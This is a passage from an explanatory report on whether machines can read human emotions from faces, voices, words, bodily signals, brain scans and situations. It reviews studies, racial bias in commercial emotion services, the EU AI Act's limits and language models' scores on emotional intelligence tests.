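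The evidence for universality is weaker in societies with less exposure to Western media. Penn State's *Anger*, a textbook chapter, describes an experiment in which 91 per cent of Spaniards, but only 7 per cent of Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea, chose a scowl as the photograph that showed anger. The islanders more often picked a wide-eyed gasp. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* likewise reports little sign of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of northern Tanzania. These studies too are about perceived emotion, so a Trobriander who doesn't see anger in a scowl might still scowl when angry. In 2019 Barrett and colleagues found no studies that had systematically measured how people in small, remote societies move their faces during emotional events.

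### Adding voice, words and setting

Defenders of emotion recognition can reply that people rarely judge feelings from a face alone, and that machines needn't either. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* shows how much context can matter, using photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency and distinctiveness. Viewers judged the emotions differently when they could read the scenario as well as see the face. Because the actors were playing a part, both findings concern portrayed and perceived emotion rather than felt emotion.

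Adding signals can help a great deal in principle. In the supermarket example, a scowl is 3.5 times as likely when staff are angry as when they aren't. Suppose a raised voice is three times as likely. If the two are otherwise unrelated, their effects on the odds multiply:

(0.05 / 0.95) × 3.5 × 3 ≈ 0.55

Odds of 0.55 correspond to a probability of about 36 per cent, up from 16 per cent with the scowl alone. The gain would be smaller if staff often scowled and raised their voices for the same innocent reason, such as trying to be heard over a noisy refrigerator.

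Newer systems can take in pictures, speech, words and surroundings together. Gemini did better than an older system on the videos of people working with a robot, but observers supplied the labels for that test. A model that sees a funeral can infer that the widow is sad, as most onlookers would, but the model and the onlookers could all miss her relief.

### Testing systems against people's own reports

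Recent tests that compare software's classifications with people's own reports of their emotions give much weaker results. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026), people talked to an AI system and reported their emotions, while software classified their facial expressions. Excluding emotions the software could not detect, it matched their reports 23.8 per cent of the time, while random guessing would have matched 16.7 per cent.

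The software mostly erred towards negative emotions. Disgust and anger made up 25 of its 40 readings, while people most often reported happiness, calmness and attention. The researchers suggest that people looked serious because they were concentrating. The study is small, and the gap between 23.8 and 16.7 per cent could easily be due to chance. A program that always answered "happiness" would probably have done better than the software.

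Training data is part of the problem. *Foundation of Affective Computing and Interaction* (2025) explains that most databases of facial expressions contain faces that people made on request. Posed expressions differ from spontaneous ones in timing and symmetry, partly because different nerve pathways control them. A model trained on posed scowls may learn to detect an expression that few angry people make.

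El-Tawil and colleagues had a similar problem with acted speech. Their audio model scored 0.26 at predicting how speakers in natural monologues rated their own valence, where 1 is perfect agreement. After they trained it further on actors' ratings of their own performances, the score fell to 0.04. Speakers' own labels are therefore not enough if the speakers are acting.

The same study shows that tone of voice and words carry different information. Models given transcripts of the natural monologues were much worse than the audio model at predicting observers' ratings of arousal (0.11 against 0.48) but better at predicting their ratings of valence (up to 0.64 against 0.42). Transcripts predicted speakers' own ratings of arousal little better than audio did. The best model for speakers' own ratings of valence used words and scored 0.34.

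More first-person data might improve these results. El-Tawil and colleagues knew of only two sets of voice recordings in which speakers had rated their own valence and arousal, and one of those was acted. So it is too early to say that a voice can't reveal how activated someone feels. For now, companies that sell systems for reading emotion from voices have very little evidence that these systems detect what speakers feel.

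### Different scores for the same smile

Errors also matter more when they fall mainly on one group. Lauren Rhue tested two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, on the official photographs of 400 professional basketball players. The photographs make a useful test because they all show men in the same job, posing for the same purpose. In The Conversation's *Emotion-reading tech fails the racial bias test*, Rhue reports that Face++ rated Black players twice as angry as white players on average, and Microsoft's service rated them three times as contemptuous.

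A difference in averages could arise because one group smiled less, so Rhue also compared players who smiled to the same degree. Both services were still more likely to assign negative emotions to Black players. *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* reports that Face++ rated Black players as angrier however much they smiled. Microsoft's service rated them as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but the gap disappeared as their smiles widened. A Black employee assessed by such a system would have to smile more broadly than white colleagues to get the same score.

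The study doesn't include the players' own reports of their feelings, so it can't show what any player felt. It still raises a serious concern, because there is no good reason to think that Black players were angrier than other players who smiled just as widely. The results cover two products as they were in early 2019, and current systems may be better or worse.

The table above illustrates what such a bias could do. Suppose a system flags anger in 35 per cent of the moments when staff are angry, whatever their race, but wrongly flags it in 10 per cent of other moments for white staff and 20 per cent for Black staff. If both groups are angry a fifth of the time, a flag is right 47 per cent of the time for white staff and 30 per cent for Black staff. A manager who trusted the flags equally for both groups would wrongly think Black staff were angry twice as often as white staff.

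### The European Union's limits

The European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education since February 2025. Recital 44, part of the Act's non-binding introduction, gives the reasons. It says that expressions of emotion vary considerably across cultures and situations, and even within one person. It lists three shortcomings of emotion recognition: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues named the same three in 2019. The recital adds that employers and schools have power over the people they would monitor, and that the systems are intrusive and could lead to discrimination.

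Under recital 18 of the Act, detecting a frown, a smile or a raised voice counts as emotion recognition only if the system uses it to infer an emotion. Canon's doors would therefore probably be legal in a Paris office, and a program that only scored how broadly shop assistants smiled might be too, even if they had to fake cheerfulness for it. The Act doesn't count pain or tiredness as emotions, so an airline can use a system that detects when its pilots are tired.

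The law allows exceptions for medical and safety reasons, such as therapy. The science doesn't justify them, because a scowl is no better evidence of anger in a clinic than in an office. They make more sense given the recital's other concern, the imbalance of power. A patient who has chosen to use a system with a therapist can tell the therapist when the system is wrong, but an employee may not dare to tell a manager.

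The European Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices. The ban therefore doesn't cover software that infers employees' moods from the wording of their emails. Yet in the monologues that El-Tawil and colleagues studied, words predicted valence better than tone of voice did. Other laws, including those on data protection, may still apply to such software.

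The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, left the ban and its exceptions in place. They added two prohibitions to the same article, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026). These concern sexual images of people who have not consented and child sexual abuse material, and they have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

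The amendments did delay some rules for emotion recognition in other places, such as shops. The Act allows it there but classes it as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk assessment. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that these duties will start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. The Act's transparency rules still took effect on 2 August 2026, so a shop already has to tell customers if it uses software to infer their emotions.

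## Reading feelings from the body and the brain

Heart rate and sweating are harder to fake than a smile, and researchers have hoped that such signals from inside the body also reflect feelings more closely. Sensors on the skin can record the heartbeat, the pulse of blood in a fingertip, breathing, muscle tension and skin conductance. According to *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, heart rate and the activity of facial muscles mainly follow valence, while skin conductance and pupil size mainly follow arousal. It is less clear whether such signals can distinguish grief from anger, which are both unpleasant. After a well-known 1962 experiment by Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer, many psychologists believed that bodily signals show only how aroused someone is.

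### Eight emotions in one person

Picard, Elias Vyzas and Jennifer Healey tested that belief in *Toward Machine Emotional Intelligence* (2001). Most experiments recorded many people for one short session and looked for averages, but this one recorded a single volunteer over several weeks, which removed the differences between people. The volunteer wore four sensors, mounted the same way each day, that measured muscle tension, skin conductance, blood pulse and breathing. During the recordings, the volunteer deliberately evoked eight states: no emotion, anger, hate, grief, platonic love, romantic love, joy and reverence.

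A program learned to identify these states from the recordings. The researchers trained it on all but one recording, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every recording. It was right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing. It could also distinguish states that were about equally arousing but differed in valence, so the signals reflected more than arousal.

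In 2003 Picard warned against concluding from this that a computer can recognise people's emotions with 80 per cent accuracy, because the program only had to choose among eight options. She compared it to early speech recognition, in which someone said a digit from one to eight and the computer identified it. A program that can do this is still far from being able to transcribe a conversation between strangers. If her volunteer had felt relief, the program would have had to label it as one of the eight options, perhaps joy.

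Emotion recognition is also harder to check than speech recognition. Picard noted that words are distinct and that people can usually tell whether a computer has recognised them correctly. The labels in her experiment were the emotions that the volunteer was trying to feel, so the 81 per cent accuracy measures recognition of felt emotion only to the extent that the volunteer succeeded in feeling them.

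Another difficulty for designers of wearable devices is that the signals for a single emotion in the experiment could vary more from day to day than the signals for different emotions varied within a day. For example, grief might give a skin conductance of 3.0 on Monday and 5.0 on a hotter Tuesday, while joy gives 3.6 and 5.6. A program that learned from Monday's readings would label both of Tuesday's readings as joy. Subtracting each day's average, 3.3 on Monday and 5.3 on Tuesday, solves the problem in this example, because grief then gives −0.3 on both days and joy gives 0.3.

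Picard's group developed its own algorithms to allow for such variation. But any simple correction like this loses information about wellbeing. If the widow grieves from morning to night, her grief is part of the day's average, and subtracting the average removes it. The program might then detect a cheerful phone call but miss the mood that lasted all day, which on Haybron's view matters more to her happiness.

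### Twelve teams with the same data

Later studies sometimes reported higher scores, but these are hard to compare. *Big team science reveals promises and limitations of machine learning efforts* (Coles, Perz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a study by Haag and colleagues, which reported 90 per cent accuracy for valence and 97 per cent for arousal. That study also recorded only one person, but this person looked at photographs, and the program predicted how other people had rated them. A prediction counted as correct if it fell within a range, and a wide enough range would make almost any program look accurate.

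Coles and colleagues, organising as EPiC, therefore ran a competition in 2023 in which every team used the same data and took the same tests. Fifty researchers took part in 12 teams. The data came from 30 volunteers at a German robotics institute, who each watched eight videos of two to three minutes. Two videos were meant to cause fear, two boredom, two relaxation and two amusement. While watching, the volunteers used a joystick to rate how they felt on 9-point scales of valence and arousal. Sensors recorded their heartbeat, blood pulse, skin conductance, breathing, skin temperature and the activity of three muscles.

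These labels are unusually good because they come from the person who had the feeling and depend very little on memory. The teams predicted the joystick ratings from the sensor data, and Coles and colleagues compared the predictions with two baselines: random guesses and the average rating in the training data. All 12 teams beat random guessing in every test, but random guessing is easy to beat. If half of a viewer's ratings are 4 and half are 6 on a scale from 1 to 9, picking any point on the scale at random misses by about 2.1 on average, while always answering 5 misses by only 1.

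The teams beat the average rating in 22 of 48 tests, or 46 per cent:

| What was new in the test | What the models had trained on | Teams that beat the average |
|---|---|---|
| The people | Other people | 7 of 12 |
| The later part of each video | The start of the same videos | 7 of 12 |
| The emotion | The other three emotions | 5 of 12 |
| The video | The other video for each emotion | 3 of 12 |

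The last row matters most for practical uses, because a phone app would have to infer its owner's feelings in situations that never repeat exactly. Nine of the 12 teams did no better than guessing the same value every time when the only change was a different video meant to cause the same emotion.

A model that beats the average may not be using the body's signals. To find out, the organisers retested three promising models with the sensor recordings replaced by random numbers. The predictions got worse in all but one case, so the models had learned something from the body. But real signals improved the predictions by at most 0.33 points on the 9-point scale, which would not usually be enough to tell a viewer who rates a video 5 from one who rates it 6.

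The 0.33 may overstate how much the signals contribute. A model trained on real heartbeats can make strange predictions when it receives noise, so the noise itself may account for some of the worse performance. Training a new model without any sensor data would be a fairer comparison. Two of the three muscles measured were in the face, one used in smiling and one in frowning, so the models may have been reading expressions as well as inner signals.

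In the tests on the later part of each video, the best team beat the average by 0.74 points, more than twice the largest improvement in the noise check. Some of that lead may have come from knowing how the same viewer had rated the start of the video, since ratings often change little over a minute or two. Coles and colleagues note that other baselines are possible, such as each person's own average, which would be harder to beat.

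The competition also showed that drawing conclusions about human nature from one model can be misleading. One team predicted new people's ratings better than it predicted ratings for later moments in the videos, which seems to suggest that feelings affect everyone's body in a similar way. Other teams used different algorithms on the same data and got the opposite result.

There are reasons not to be too pessimistic. The videos were short, the volunteers sat in a laboratory, and boredom and relaxation are much milder than the emotions Picard expected machines to recognise. Several teams wanted more data, more time or faster computers. A panic attack would probably be much easier to detect than mild amusement, though most moments in a person's life are closer to mild amusement.

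### Whether emotions have bodily fingerprints

Some theories of emotion imply that better sensors and more data will eventually solve the problem. According to these theories, each emotion has a typical pattern of activity in the autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart, sweat glands and other organs without conscious effort. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* calls this the "fingerprints hypothesis". On this view, anger might look a little different each time and still be recognisable, just as a person's fingerprints smudge and vary with pressure but still identify them.

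The largest test of this idea is a meta-analysis by Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*. It combined 202 laboratory studies in which researchers evoked emotions and measured the body's responses. Many measures changed during emotions, but the patterns did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another, and responses varied a lot within each emotion. Barrett, whose theory predicts this result, co-wrote the meta-analysis.

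An earlier review by Sylvia Kreibig seems to disagree with Siegel's finding, but both can be right. *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation* relies on Kreibig's review of 134 studies, which found that anger changed the body in a consistent direction in most studies, for instance by raising the heart rate and making the intervals between heartbeats more regular. But other emotions may cause the same changes. If fear also raises the heart rate, a racing heart is good evidence that something is happening but poor evidence of which emotion it is.

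Researchers can also look for recurring states of the body without first sorting the data by emotion. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* applied this approach to healthy older adults watching emotional clips, and found that some bodily states occurred more often during certain clips. This is some evidence for a link between bodily states and emotions, but everyone saw the clips in the same order, so growing tiredness could explain part of the pattern.

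Emotions could still have fingerprints that are peculiar to one person, which might explain why Picard's program did so well with its single volunteer. *Context-aware experience sampling* is a better test of that possibility because it followed people through their daily lives. Ordinary wearables have trouble in daily life because climbing stairs raises the heart rate as much as an argument does. The researchers therefore asked for a report only when a person's heart activity changed substantially while they were not moving. They then grouped each person's recordings by similarity, without using the reports.

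People differed in the number and kind of bodily patterns they had. More importantly, the same pattern in the same person could accompany different ratings and emotion words. The widow's wristband might learn to recognise her faster heartbeat and breathing in her kitchen, but that pattern could accompany guilt on Monday and worry about money on Thursday. Collecting data from one person over a long time, as Picard proposed, is still better than using averages for everyone, but the machine would also need information about what was happening in the kitchen at the time.

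Wearables look more useful for estimating changes over weeks. *Monitoring Changes in Depression Severity Using Wearable and Mobile Sensors* (2020), an earlier study by Picard and Pedrelli's group, followed 31 patients for eight weeks. Estimates from wristbands and phones had a correlation of 0.46 to 0.7 with clinicians' ratings, depending on the model, and were typically off by four or five points on a scale that runs to 52. Long periods help because depression changes how people sleep and move, and a wristband measures both well. The study was small, though, and a correlation of this kind can come partly from distinguishing patients who are generally more depressed from those who are less so, rather than from detecting when a patient gets worse.

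### Training a decoder on the brain

The heart responds to many things besides feelings, so it makes sense to look at the brain, which is closer to where feelings arise. A brain decoder is a model that estimates a mental state from brain activity. Many decoders use functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen. These changes follow nerve cell activity with a delay of a few seconds, and the scanner records them in tens of thousands of tiny cubes called voxels.

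To train a decoder for pain, researchers apply heat to people's skin at various temperatures, scan their brains and collect their pain ratings. They then look for a weight for each voxel so that the weighted sum comes close to the ratings:

estimated pain = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the activity in the first voxel and w₁ is its weight. A dataset usually has far more voxels than scans, so many sets of weights would fit the training ratings perfectly by chance. Researchers guard against this by penalizing large weights or by compressing the voxels into a smaller number of patterns. The real test is to fix the weights and apply them to scans of people who were not in the training data.

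One of the strongest results comes from *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain* (Wager, Atlas and colleagues, 2013), which reports four studies with 114 people in total. The team built the decoder, or "signature", in one group and tested it on 33 new people. It correctly identified 93 per cent of the cases of painful heat (sensitivity) and 93 per cent of the cases of harmless warmth (specificity).

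The signature's response also fell substantially when people received remifentanil, a powerful opioid that relieves pain without cooling the skin, which suggests that the decoder was detecting pain rather than heat. The task was easier than the competition on videos because heat pain is intense, has an obvious cause that researchers can adjust, and most people roughly agree about what counts as more of it.

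A hospital can't put a scanner beside every bed, so other researchers try to detect pain from signals that are cheaper to record. *The AI4Pain Grand Challenge 2025* (Fernandez-Rojas, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) invited teams to classify pain as absent, low or high from skin conductance, blood pulse, breathing and blood oxygen. In the organisers' baseline models, blood pulse was the best single signal, and combining signals improved the results. Models must work on people they weren't trained on, which is the right test for a device meant for new patients.

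Implanted electrodes can record for longer than a scanner and pick up faster changes. They measure electrical activity directly, and a decoder typically learns from the strength of that activity at different frequencies. Because implanting them requires surgery, the samples are tiny. *Mood variations decoded from multi-site intracranial human brain activity* (Sani, Yang and colleagues, 2018) studied seven people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains. The patients filled in a mood questionnaire from time to time over several days, and a separate decoder for each patient could track how their answers changed.

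Shirvalkar, Prosky and colleagues (2023) studied chronic pain over months in *First-in-human prediction of chronic pain state using intracranial neural biomarkers*. Four patients reported their pain several times a day while electrodes recorded from two regions at the front of the brain. Decoders trained on these recordings could predict how severe each patient's pain was, mostly from sustained activity in one of the regions. When the researchers caused pain with heat, the activity was brief. A decoder that detects pain from heat well could therefore be poor at detecting chronic pain.

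These results show that a person's brain activity can carry information about their mood or chronic pain from one day to another. But each decoder was trained on one patient's data, so the results don't show that it would work for anyone else. A new patient would have to provide many reports of their mood or pain before the electrodes became useful.

### Reverse inference

Newspapers sometimes report that a brain region "lit up" and conclude that the person felt fear or love. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack examined this reasoning, which he called "reverse inference", in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006). Researchers can frighten people and scan them to measure how often a region is active when people are afraid. As with scowls and anger, we can't work out from this figure alone how likely someone is to be afraid when the region is active.

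Activity in a single brain region is usually a poor guide to which emotion a person is feeling. Popular accounts link the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, with fear, and the insula with disgust. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* describes both regions as involved in these emotions but neither necessary nor sufficient for feeling them. An earlier meta-analysis, described in *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience*, found that every area that responded to one basic emotion also responded to at least one other.

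Decoders do better because they use the whole pattern, and two emotions can involve the same regions in different proportions. *Identifying Emotions on the Basis of Neural Activation* applied this idea to actors who evoked nine emotions in a scanner, as Picard's volunteer had done with sensors. The decoder identified emotions better than chance even in people whose scans it had not trained on. The Bayesian model was 66 per cent accurate at identifying which of five emotions a study had evoked, compared with about 20 per cent for guessing. But it classified the average results of whole studies, which are much less noisy than a single person's scan.

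Whole patterns reduce the risk of reverse inference without removing it. Wager and colleagues tested their pain signature on 40 people who had recently been through an unwanted break-up and who looked at photographs of their former partner. The signature distinguished physical pain from this social pain with a sensitivity of 85 per cent and a specificity of 73 per cent, so it mistook rejection for physical pain 27 per cent of the time. If physical pain accounts for a fifth of the scans and rejection for the rest, then:

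P(physical pain, given a positive result) = (0.20 × 0.85) / (0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.27) ≈ 0.44

With equal numbers of each, the probability would be 76 per cent. The signature did much better, at 95 per cent, when it only had to choose which of two scans showed physical pain. That result is useful for comparing two conditions in a laboratory, but a doctor with a single scan cannot make that comparison. Picard's program had its task made easier in a similar way, because it chose from eight options.

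Researchers can measure a decoder's specificity only against the states they thought to include. The pain signature has passed tests against warmth, the anticipation of pain and the memory of pain, and a harder test against rejection. If an untested state produced a similar pattern, the published specificity would be too high for anyone in that state.

*Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* raises a related worry about decoders for emotions. Researchers begin with categories such as anger and fear and choose stories, films or music that show the clearest or most common cases of each. That selection would leave out the widow's relief at having slept, mixed with guilt about the relief, because the mixture is not a typical case of any category. When a decoder separates the brain recordings, researchers may announce that they have found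 the "biomarker" of fear, but the decoder may have learned only what distinguishes one set of typical frightening clips from one set of typical sad ones.

### Japan's Maemuki project

The most ambitious current attempt to combine these methods is a Japanese project on *maemuki*, which means looking forward. Makiko Yamada leads it at the National Institutes for Quantum Science and Technology, with support from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public funding body. JST's *Realization of a society where people can live a Maemuki (forward-looking) life* describes maemuki as a constructive, forward-oriented mindset that people can maintain in adversity. The widow could have a strong maemuki mindset while grieving, so even a perfect maemuki score would measure only one part of her wellbeing.

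The BBC reported on the project in November 2026, and the Bengali-language newspaper Ajker Patrika published a summary of the report that describes some of the experiments. In one, people look at a simple mark on a screen while a camera records their pupil size and tiny eye movements. In another, they see pleasant or unpleasant pictures inside an MRI scanner. They can also walk on a treadmill through a virtual forest while the system estimates their mood from their movements, heartbeat and eyes. They hear songbirds if the estimate is positive and crows if it is negative.

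The forest is a clever way to make an invisible estimate noticeable, and people can try changing their pace or breathing to bring back the songbirds. But a wrong estimate may become true, because several minutes of crows might make a contented person gloomy.

The project's labels come from a questionnaire. In its first year, according to JST's *Development and Measurement of Maemuki (Forward-looking) indices*, the team interviewed healthy adults and top athletes about maemuki and used the interviews to draft the questionnaire. One sample question is whether people think their future is bright. The team then planned to build an app, Body2Positive, that would estimate the questionnaire score from bodily signals. Even if the app estimated that score perfectly, someone who habitually gives cheerful answers would get a cheerful estimate.

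*逆境の中でも前向きに生きられる社会の実現* (Yamada, 2022) set out a timetable: a finished questionnaire by 2024, estimates from the body by 2026, and a way of making such estimates without people noticing by 2031. Unnoticed measurement is scientifically attractive because people behave differently when they know someone is observing them. But it would take away their chance to say that the estimate is wrong. JST now describes the project's 2032 goal more gently, as assessing people in everyday settings and connecting the results to personal support.

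The evidence so far comes mostly from small groups. *実施状況報告書 2024年度版*, Yamada's project report for fiscal 2024, describes recordings of posture, heartbeat, breathing, eye movements and brain waves from 40 people. Another 16 had brain scans, and 30 walked on a treadmill to test whether walking made them more forward-looking. People who stooped more tended to be more depressed, and people who walked faster tended to be more optimistic about their own future. These are correlations, and the team was still testing whether changing someone's posture changes their mood.

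The same report applies a whole-brain emotion decoder to the effects of walking and suggests that walking suppresses negative emotions. This reverse inference is only as reliable as the decoder's ability to distinguish negative emotions from everything else that walking changes, such as alertness. The team also collected people's own reports in the treadmill study, which are the right comparison for the decoder's results.

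By the end of fiscal 2025 the project had built models that predict states related to maemuki from several kinds of bodily data. In snowboarding competitions, measurements of the brain and body just before a run were associated with athletes' rankings. Rankings don't depend on a questionnaire, but they measure performance, and an unhappy athlete can still perform well. JST's *Progress Report* on measuring maemuki describes Body2Positive as a prototype that the team has yet to evaluate for accuracy and ability to generalise. A parallel JST *Progress Report*, on support and training, suggests that brain activity related to the body's internal state could serve as an "objective indicator" of maemuki. It would be objective in that people wouldn't have to answer questions during the recording, but the researchers still need people's answers to find out whether the activity indicates maemuki.

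JST's *Maximizing well-being and agency on the basis of interpersonal comparison* describes a sister project, led by Kenji Matsumoto of Tamagawa University, that goes further and aims to find brain indicators of happiness that researchers can compare between people. Such an indicator would have the same problem as Ann's and Ben's pain ratings, because researchers would still have to assume that identical readings mean equally strong feelings.

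### When the decoder and the person disagree

Research on placebos shows the practical effect of this dependence on reports. People given a dummy cream or pill that they believe is a painkiller often report less pain. *Placebo Effects on the Neurologic Pain Signature* (Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager, 2018) combined scans of 603 people from 20 studies to see whether placebos also reduce the pain signature. Placebos lowered pain ratings moderately but had only a very small effect on the signature.

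One explanation is that people who take a placebo hurt nearly as much as before but describe the pain more mildly, perhaps to please the experimenter. Another is that they really hurt less, because the placebo acts on parts of the brain that contribute to the unpleasantness of pain but aren't included in the signature. The signature alone can't show which explanation is right. Researchers trust it because it matched people's ratings when they were exposed to heat, and the two may no longer match after a placebo.

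Other evidence could help. If people on a placebo also moved more freely, asked for less medicine and held their hand against the heat for longer, we would have more reason to believe their reports. If only their ratings changed, the signature would deserve more weight. In either case the decoder would be one source of evidence among several, like the friend and the wristband in Jodie's case, though a more informative one.

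The disagreement is hardest to resolve for patients who can't speak. A decoder could matter most to someone with severe dementia or a patient who seems unconscious after an accident, since doctors otherwise have to guess from groans and grimaces. But the weights come from data on people who could rate their pain, most of them healthy volunteers. Brain damage might change how pain appears on a scan, or leave the pattern in place when the patient feels nothing. A high reading would still be a good reason to give such a patient a painkiller, because untreated severe pain does so much harm, but a low reading would be a much weaker reason to withhold one.

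## Predicting feelings from situations and life circumstances

A friend who hears that a woman's husband has died after a long illness can guess that she is sad without seeing her face or measuring her pulse, because the friend knows how people usually feel after a bereavement. Machine learning models can make the same kind of guess from a video of an event, a written description of it or a list of facts about someone's life. Because these models receive no signal from the person whose feelings they predict, a brave smile can't mislead them, but they also can't detect an unusual reaction, such as the widow feeling relieved.

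### Guessing how a video makes people feel

In *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) made what was then the largest attempt to predict feelings from events on video. They collected 61,046 videos, averaging 14 seconds each, and removed the sound so that a model would have to rely on what happened and not on cues such as sad music. About 13 online workers watched each video, used Cowen and Keltner's list of 27 emotions to report which ones they felt most strongly, and rated the intensity of each from 1 to 10. These are first-person labels, because the viewers reported their own feelings and not those of the people on screen.

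The researchers trained several models on 50,000 of the videos and tested them on the rest. A prediction counted as correct if the emotion the model ranked highest was among the three that viewers had reported most strongly. The best model, VideoMAE, was right 68.9 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have scored 11.1 per cent, but always guessing amusement, the most common emotion, scored 35.7 per cent.

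This way of scoring is generous. In one of the study's examples, 36 per cent of viewers reported awe, and no other emotion was more common. A model that answered "awe" would almost certainly have been correct, although nearly two thirds of the viewers had not reported it. Mazeika and colleagues also calculated how many emotions each video evoked:

number of emotions = e^(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is each emotion's share of the responses, so a video that evokes two emotions equally scores 2. Because most videos evoked a wide range of emotions, a single best guess about the emotion a video evokes will be wrong for many of its viewers.

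### From comparisons to a pleasantness score

For a second dataset, the researchers showed people pairs of videos and asked which was more pleasant. People agree more when they compare two videos than when they place each one on a scale. The model gives every video a score, f, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(video j is more pleasant than video i) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(f(j) − f(i))))

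If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If j leads by 1 it is 73 per cent, and if j leads by 2 it is 88 per cent. During training, the penalty for each pair is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the video that people preferred. The penalty is 0.13 if that probability was 88 per cent and 2.13 if it was 12 per cent. Training adjusts the model to lower the total penalty over about 11,000 comparisons. The model can then give any video a continuous score, although it was never given scores to learn from.

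After training on another collection of videos to recognise human actions, the best model chose the more pleasant video in 86.7 per cent of pairs. Without that training, it managed only 63.4 per cent. When it had to put three or four videos in order, it got the whole order right only 44.6 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent for chance. This drop is too large to come only from small errors adding up, so the rankings must have contained harder pairs than average, probably because neighbours in a ranking tend to be close in pleasantness. A ranking of four videos contains three neighbouring pairs, so if those pairs had been of average difficulty, a model that got 13.3 per cent of them wrong would still have got at least 60 per cent of the rankings right.

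The researchers also tried to predict the preferences from viewers' reported emotions, without using the video. Reported joy alone was almost useless, with 51 per cent accuracy, partly because the researchers had chosen many pairs that evoked similar emotions. A dozen strangers' reports of all 27 emotions gave 89.6 per cent, slightly more than the model achieved from the videos.

These pleasantness scores have no natural zero, because adding 100 to every score leaves the differences between them, and so all the predictions, unchanged. The scores can rank a video of a puppy above one of a traffic jam, but they can't show whether watching the traffic jam is better or worse than feeling nothing in particular. They lack the neutral point that Bentham's sum needs.

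The size of a gap between two scores is also hard to interpret, because the formula ties it to how consistently people choose one situation over the other, not how much better they feel. Nearly everyone may prefer a beach to a car crash, and a sunny beach to a slightly cloudier one. Those two comparisons alone would not make the first gap larger than the second.

Nine people judged each pair, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which eight or nine of them agreed. If 90 per cent of the public prefer one of the videos, the pair has about a 77 per cent chance of being kept. If 60 per cent prefer it, the chance is only about 7 per cent. The filter makes sense for teaching a model tastes that most people share, but it removed nearly all the disagreement between people. A video of a funeral might comfort one widow and upset another, and a pair containing it would probably have been removed.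 The 86.7 per cent therefore describes how well the model does when almost everyone would give the same answer. Mazeika and colleagues warn that their labels don't represent how individuals or other cultures would respond, and discourage using them in real products.

### Tests of emotional understanding

A language model can work from a few written sentences instead of a video. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models, including ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3, five tests that psychologists use to measure people's emotional intelligence. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people in the tests' original studies. Three of the tests are about how to handle an emotion. The other two involve working out what a character feels, and on these the models scored 78 and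 85 per cent, compared with 60 and 67 per cent for people.

In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the options for how Alfonso most likely feels are joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness. According to appraisal theory, the answer is relief, because something bad has ended. The models could have seen some of the questions during training, since several of the tests are available online. But ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests, and 467 people found them about as difficult overall as the originals. Other people rated few of the new scenarios as similar to the old ones. Writing such questions would be hard without a good general knowledge of which situations cause which feelings.

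*Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports a close match between models' ratings and people's. Models do less well on harder tests. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2025 on 480 questions written for the study in English and Chinese. The best score for predicting an emotion was 55 per cent in English (GPT-5) and 57 per cent in Chinese (Claude Sonnet 4). When a character was hiding an emotion, no model got more than 38 per cent right in English, although GPT-5 reached 58 per cent in Chinese.

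One question about hidden emotions describes a junior employee whose senior colleague calls a proposal "immature" without saying what is wrong with it. The junior replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models answered that the junior felt aggrieved, but the correct answer in the key is aversion or dissatisfaction. A real employee could easily feel both. Newer models may well score higher, but a higher score would mean only that they agree more often with the experts who wrote the key.

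The main limit of all these tests as evidence about feelings is the answer key. Alfonso is fictional, so nobody can check the key by asking him how he feels. A real person in his position might regret losing a difficult boss who had taught him everything he knew, but the test would mark a model wrong for predicting regret.

### The typical reaction and one person's reaction

Knowing how people usually react is different from knowing how a particular person will react. One can write a person's reaction to an event as the sum of two parts:

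y(person, event) = m(event) + d(person, event)

Here m is the average reaction to the event and d is how far this person departs from it. Suppose that m has a variance of 1.0 across events and d has a variance of 1.5. A model that knows every average reaction perfectly, and nothing about individuals, would score an R-squared of 1.0 / (1.0 + 1.5) = 0.40 when tested on single people. If researchers instead test it on the average of 13 people's reactions, most of the individual departures cancel out, and its score rises to

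1.0 / (1.0 + 1.5 / 13) ≈ 0.90

The model is the same in both cases. Studies that compare its answers with averages, or with an expert's idea of the likely answer, will therefore make it look much better at predicting an individual's feelings than it is.

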